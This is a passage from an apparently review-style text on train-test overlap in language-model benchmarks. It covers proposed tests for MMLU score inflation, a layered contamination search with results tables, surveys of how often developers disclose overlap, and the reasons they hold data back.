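Neema and colleagues attribute the pairs above 0.9 to "a set of topics that any one would study". This is plausible, but accidental duplicates can raise a score as much as copied ones.

For the explanation to be evidence against inflation, they would need a set of newly written exam questions in the same subjects (a fresh replica) with equally close matches in the corpus. The matches would then be an ordinary benefit of studying the subject, and the MMLU score would be a fair guide to performance on other exams.

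The decisive test would be to give both versions of the model those new questions. A gain of about three points on them would show that the model had learned the subjects from the books, whatever the overlap with MMLU. The test would need at least as many questions as the original 1,450, because a three-point difference is hard to detect. The other benchmarks in the paper cannot replace this test. The 3B model gained 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.2 on GPQA, but both consist of science questions, and the GPQA gain amounts to ten questions on a test where the model scores little better than guessing.

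A first step requiring fewer resources would be to search the whole corpus again, this time for the ten passages closest to each MMLU question. A language model could then judge which of the resulting 14,500 pairs are duplicates, and the researchers could compare the gains on questions with and without a duplicate.

### A check in layers

The developers of the cybersecurity model in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* count from the test side and report each stage of the search separately. They look for exact copies, then for test items with more than half of their tokens in shared 8-grams, then for close embeddings, and finally have a language model judge the embedding matches. These are some of their results for public fine-tuning datasets, as percentages of test items:

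| Training data and benchmark | Exact copy | 8-grams | Embedding | Embedding and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, GSM8K | 0 | 0.15 | 82.99 | 4.4 |
| OpenOrca, GSM8K | 0 | 0.08 | 90.60 | 0.8 |
| Tulu 3, HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Open-Platypus, MATH | 97.80 | 42.78 | 99.78 | 91.0 |
| Primus-Reasoning, CTIBench root causes | 83.10 | 78.80 | 91.50 | 74.9 |
| Primus-Reasoning, CTIBench multiple choice | 33.40 | 32.04 | 13.48 | 10.2 |

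The judge rejected about 95% of the embedding matches between Tulu 3's data and GSM8K. A reader who saw only the embedding column would conclude that the data contain most of that benchmark. On HumanEval, the 8-gram search found nothing, as expected, since the Tulu 3 developers had already removed n-gram matches, but the judge accepted almost half of the embedding matches.

The last three rows are a test of the method. The makers of Open-Platypus disclosed that it contains MATH problems, and the makers of Primus-Reasoning disclosed that it contains items from CTIBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The search found heavy overlap in each case. Neema and colleagues have no such control, so their low figures could come from clean data or from a search that misses overlap.

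For the CTIBench multiple-choice questions, exact matching caught 33.4% of items, while the embedding search caught only 13.48%, presumably because it discards pairs with a similarity above 0.95. The last column is therefore not the total overlap, and the developers should also have reported the share of items caught by at least one stage. The 8-gram result for MATH is odd, since an exact copy of a problem should share all its 8-grams.

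The developers give no error rates for the judge, so the 46.3% for HumanEval could be well off. They say the judge checks a subset of matches, yet they list a judged percentage for every combination of dataset and benchmark. The most serious gap is that the tables cover other people's datasets but not the mixture the developers used to train their own model. Their method is better than the one in *From Amateur to Master*, but it gives readers less information about the advertised scores.

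In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a 3.2% overlap between their synthetic chat data and AlpacaEval 2.0, against 5.3% for UltraFeedback, an older public dataset. Training on their data gave about twice the win rate of training on UltraFeedback, so overlap is unlikely to explain the difference. But their figures need checking, because they report 1.7% for MT-Bench, which has 80 prompts, and 1.7% of 80 is 1.36, which is not a whole number of prompts.

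### How common disclosure is

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine passed. Four had open training data, and five came with published overlap figures or an account of filtering before training:

| Developer | Stated method | Extent |
|---|---|---|
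| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Search for three random 50-character strings from each test item | 6 of 8 public tests |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Share of each item's tokens in matching 8-grams, with a separate cut-off for each test | 15 tests |
| Alibaba (Qwen2) | 13-gram search, with scores recalculated on the unmatched items | 8 of 14 tests |
| Apple (Apple Intelligence) | Removal of documents sharing uncommon runs of 4 to 13 tokens with a test | 12 of 24 tests |
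| Writer (Palmyra X) | 13-gram search with a script from the reviewers | 27 test sets, 13 of them with some overlap |

All five methods check for copied text. Writer, Alibaba and Apple supplied the necessary details only after the reviewers contacted them. Asking developers can evidently get them to disclose details, though most of those who failed the first review did not respond with enough to pass.

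*What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores 41 entries for language-model releases on what they disclose about pretraining. All 41 describe their training stages, but none gets credit for reporting train-test overlap, compared with nine in 30 in the earlier review. This doesn't show that disclosure has declined, because much of the difference comes from a stricter rule that requires an overlap figure for every capability test reported. Llama 3.1 passed the earlier review but fails this one because some of its overlap results are missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is better evidence of a general decline in openness. Its average company score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and it lists overlap reporting as one of the weak points.

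The 2026 reports already discussed are uneven. NVIDIA's gives the share of test questions affected, while K2-Horizon's gives a share of training documents. Small projects can also report a check clearly. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), on a model trained on a single graphics processor, gives the matching rule, breaks down the 23 removed examples by benchmark, and adds that the check is "not a proof of zero contamination".

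### Why publish, and why developers hold back

Zhang and colleagues compare an overlap figure to a confidence interval, which helps readers interpret the result it accompanies. Their main example is GPT-4 on CodeForces problems. OpenAI had reported no contamination, but an outside user found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. They argue that overlap statistics would have made the cause clear, but statistics from a string search might not have, because such a search can miss overlap. Publishing the matched pairs and the method would at least have let others see what the search could miss.

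Developers have understandable reasons to keep the training data itself private. Licences may forbid redistribution, and web text can contain personal or copyrighted material, as noted in the report on *L20-Edu-135M*. For a large company, the choice of data is presumably also a trade secret, and releasing the data could invite lawsuits.

A developer can still publish overlap *figures*. Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer run a public script on its private data and send only a score for each test item to an outside group, which calculates and publishes the totals. Almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share such scores if the items stayed anonymous, and one was willing to share the matching n-grams. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others adopted the procedure. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives, and a developer that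 reports overlap may look worse than a competitor that never checked.

The procedure still relies on the developer to run the script on all the data, including the fine-tuning sets. Outsiders can partly check this with canary strings, unique markers that some benchmark authors put in their files. If a developer reports no overlap but its model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, the search was probably incomplete. However, the string sometimes appears on pages that contain none of the test items.
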